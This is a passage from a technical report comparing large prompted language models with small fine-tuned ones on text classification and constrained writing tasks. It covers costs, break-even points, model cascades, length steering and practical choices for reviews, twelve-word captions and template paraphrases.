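Sending GPT-3.5 twenty answers at a time cut its price to $4.80 and would push the break-even point to about 23 million answers. But the cost of mistakes can matter more than the price of the model, and RoBERTa was much more accurate. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) was 96 percent, against 79 percent for GPT-3.5 without examples. If F1 is treated as the share of correct answers and each mistake costs ten cents, RoBERTa saves another 1.7 cents per answer. The break-even point at GPT-3.5's original price then drops to about 590,000 answers.

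GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but large models still cost more to run than small ones. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of sorting a million encyclopedia entries at $7 to $11 with small fine-tuned models and $463 to $2,702 with GPT-4o or Claude. The large models were no more accurate than the best small model on that task. Training is a modest part of the total cost. In *MELABenchv1* (2025), a comparison on Maltese language tasks, training the small model mT5-Small took about as much computation as using it a million times.

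People have to label data for classes such as survey topics, but a program can label data for many writing constraints at no cost. Any existing sentence is a correct answer to a request for a sentence of that length, and Sun and colleagues built their word-count test from novels and stories in this way. For exact lengths, F consists mostly of training time and a developer's wages. For style or sentiment structure as a company defines it, people still have to write or judge the examples.

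Fine-tuning a model for a specialised task can take only a few hundred examples. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write short statements of what customers need, based on their comments. Performance improved as the number of examples rose from 75 to 600, then levelled off. Examples from four of the ten product categories worked as well as examples from all ten, which suggests that the skill carried over to new products. A small model can be enough for a fixed extraction task. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 96.6 percent at finding merchants' names in bank transactions.

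Small specialised models are less reliable on kinds of text they were not trained on. In *SENSESHIFT*, the small sentiment system trained on reviews did worse on stories than a prompted large model. A developer should therefore test a small model on the texts it will receive, and expect to retrain it if the task changes. A large model usually needs only a new prompt, and it can use tools such as a word counter without retraining.

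### Combining large and small models

The Walmart team got its best result by using both models. It classified every answer with RoBERTa first and used GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5 percent at 4.4 percent of GPT-3.5's usual running cost.

In writing, a checker can do the same job as the confidence score, and do it better if it is exact. The small model writes first, and the large one gets only the failures. The average cost is

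c(small) + (1 − S(small)) · c(large)

The saving depends on how often the small model succeeds. The fine-tuned GPT-2 of 2023 met both the word count and the required ending 60 percent of the time, so 40 percent of requests would still go to the large model. These would tend to be the hard ones, so the large model would probably succeed on them less often than it does on average.

A system can also reverse the order, with a large model writing the draft and a small one repairing it. This works well for missing keywords, which an editor like CBART can insert almost anywhere. It works less well for exact lengths, because cutting two words may spoil a good sentence, and the system has to check the meaning again after the repair.

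A small model can also steer a larger one while it writes. In Zhang and colleagues' *Length Value Model*, Qwen2.5-7B proposes its 15 most probable tokens at each step. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then predicts how much text would follow each of them, and the software picks the token whose prediction best matches the length still required. The small model predicts the number of remaining tokens r on a compressed scale:

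value = −(1 − γʳ)

With γ = 0.997, the value is −0.26 when 100 tokens remain and −0.95 when 1,000 remain. This scale keeps very long texts from dominating the training. No one has to label the data, because the number of tokens left at each point can be counted from the finished text.

Steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact lengths from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100 in one pass. The best of the large commercial models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, scored 53.2. With steering, Qwen scored 73.8 after two rounds of revision and 83.6 after eight, compared with 71.3 after eight rounds without steering. The test measured only length, so the effect on the writing is unknown, and people rarely ask for a length in tokens. Writing took 4.55 times as long when the small model scored every step, and 1.9 times as long when it scored only the steps where Qwen was uncertain.

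Enforcement during decoding also benefits from a capable model. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a method that draws tokens and rejects those that break the constraint. It runs faster when the model is already likely to meet the constraint, because it rejects fewer tokens. Stating the constraint in the prompt therefore makes sense even when software will enforce it.

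### Reviews with a given sentiment

Suppose a developer needs 5,000 positive and negative reviews of varied products to test a shop's search page. No program can check sentiment exactly, and one misjudged review does little harm. A prompted large model is the natural choice because it can write about any product, and LLaMA2 already came within two points of the best specialised system in the 2025 re-test.

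A classifier is a useful filter here because most of the texts are already right. If 90 percent of them have the requested sentiment, and the classifier accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, then 98.8 percent of the accepted texts are right. The filter discards 18 percent of all texts, which is an acceptable loss at this volume.

A small model becomes attractive when there are millions of reviews, or when the reviews must match the company's own numerical scale. The company would also need a checker for that scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs of texts, scored fear of immigration almost as well as a prompted model with 72 billion.

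### Captions of exactly twelve words

The best choice for most users is a large model that is told how many words it wrote after each failed attempt, since a one-line program can do the counting. In Zhan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the exact number of words 82.3 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would be exact 99.4 percent of the time. The real figure will be lower, because a model that has failed once is more likely to fail again and because 82.3 percent is an average over targets from 5 to 12 words, some of which are harder than others.

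The feedback should include the word count and whether the answer was too short or too long. In a second run of the plain instruction, 31.5 percent of answers were too short and 19.3 percent too long, so a general warning to be brief would often make the error worse. A model that can run code can count the words itself before it answers. The developer should still count the words in the final caption with the program that decides whether to accept it, since the model's code may treat a dash or a hyphen differently.

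A small model with constrained decoding is the better choice if there are millions of captions to write or the tool has to work offline. Methods such as Ctrl-G guarantee the word count, and the automaton for a twelve-word caption is tiny. Only a comparison on real pictures or products can show whether the captions read well enough.

### Paraphrases that follow a template

Paraphrasing to a required structure is the hardest of the three jobs to automate, because a parser can check the structure but not the meaning. If every paraphrase has to follow the same few templates, a small model trained for the purpose is probably the better choice. AESOP followed a required structure far more closely than ChatGPT did in 2023, though a current model might come closer.

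The main obstacle is data. Ordinary training for paraphrase needs many aligned pairs of sentences, as Perełkiewicz and colleagues point out, and the range of those pairs limits how good the model can be. Their system needs no pairs but offers no control over structure. A company could have a large model write candidate paraphrases, keep those whose structure passes the parser, have people remove the ones that change the meaning, and train the small model on the rest. Mathur and colleagues propose a similar mix of model-written and human-labelled data for classification.

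If each request brings a new template, a large model given an example sentence is more practical. The parser's report can go back to the model after each failure. For exam questions or safety notices, a person should read every accepted paraphrase, because a paraphrase can match the template and still have lost the word "not".
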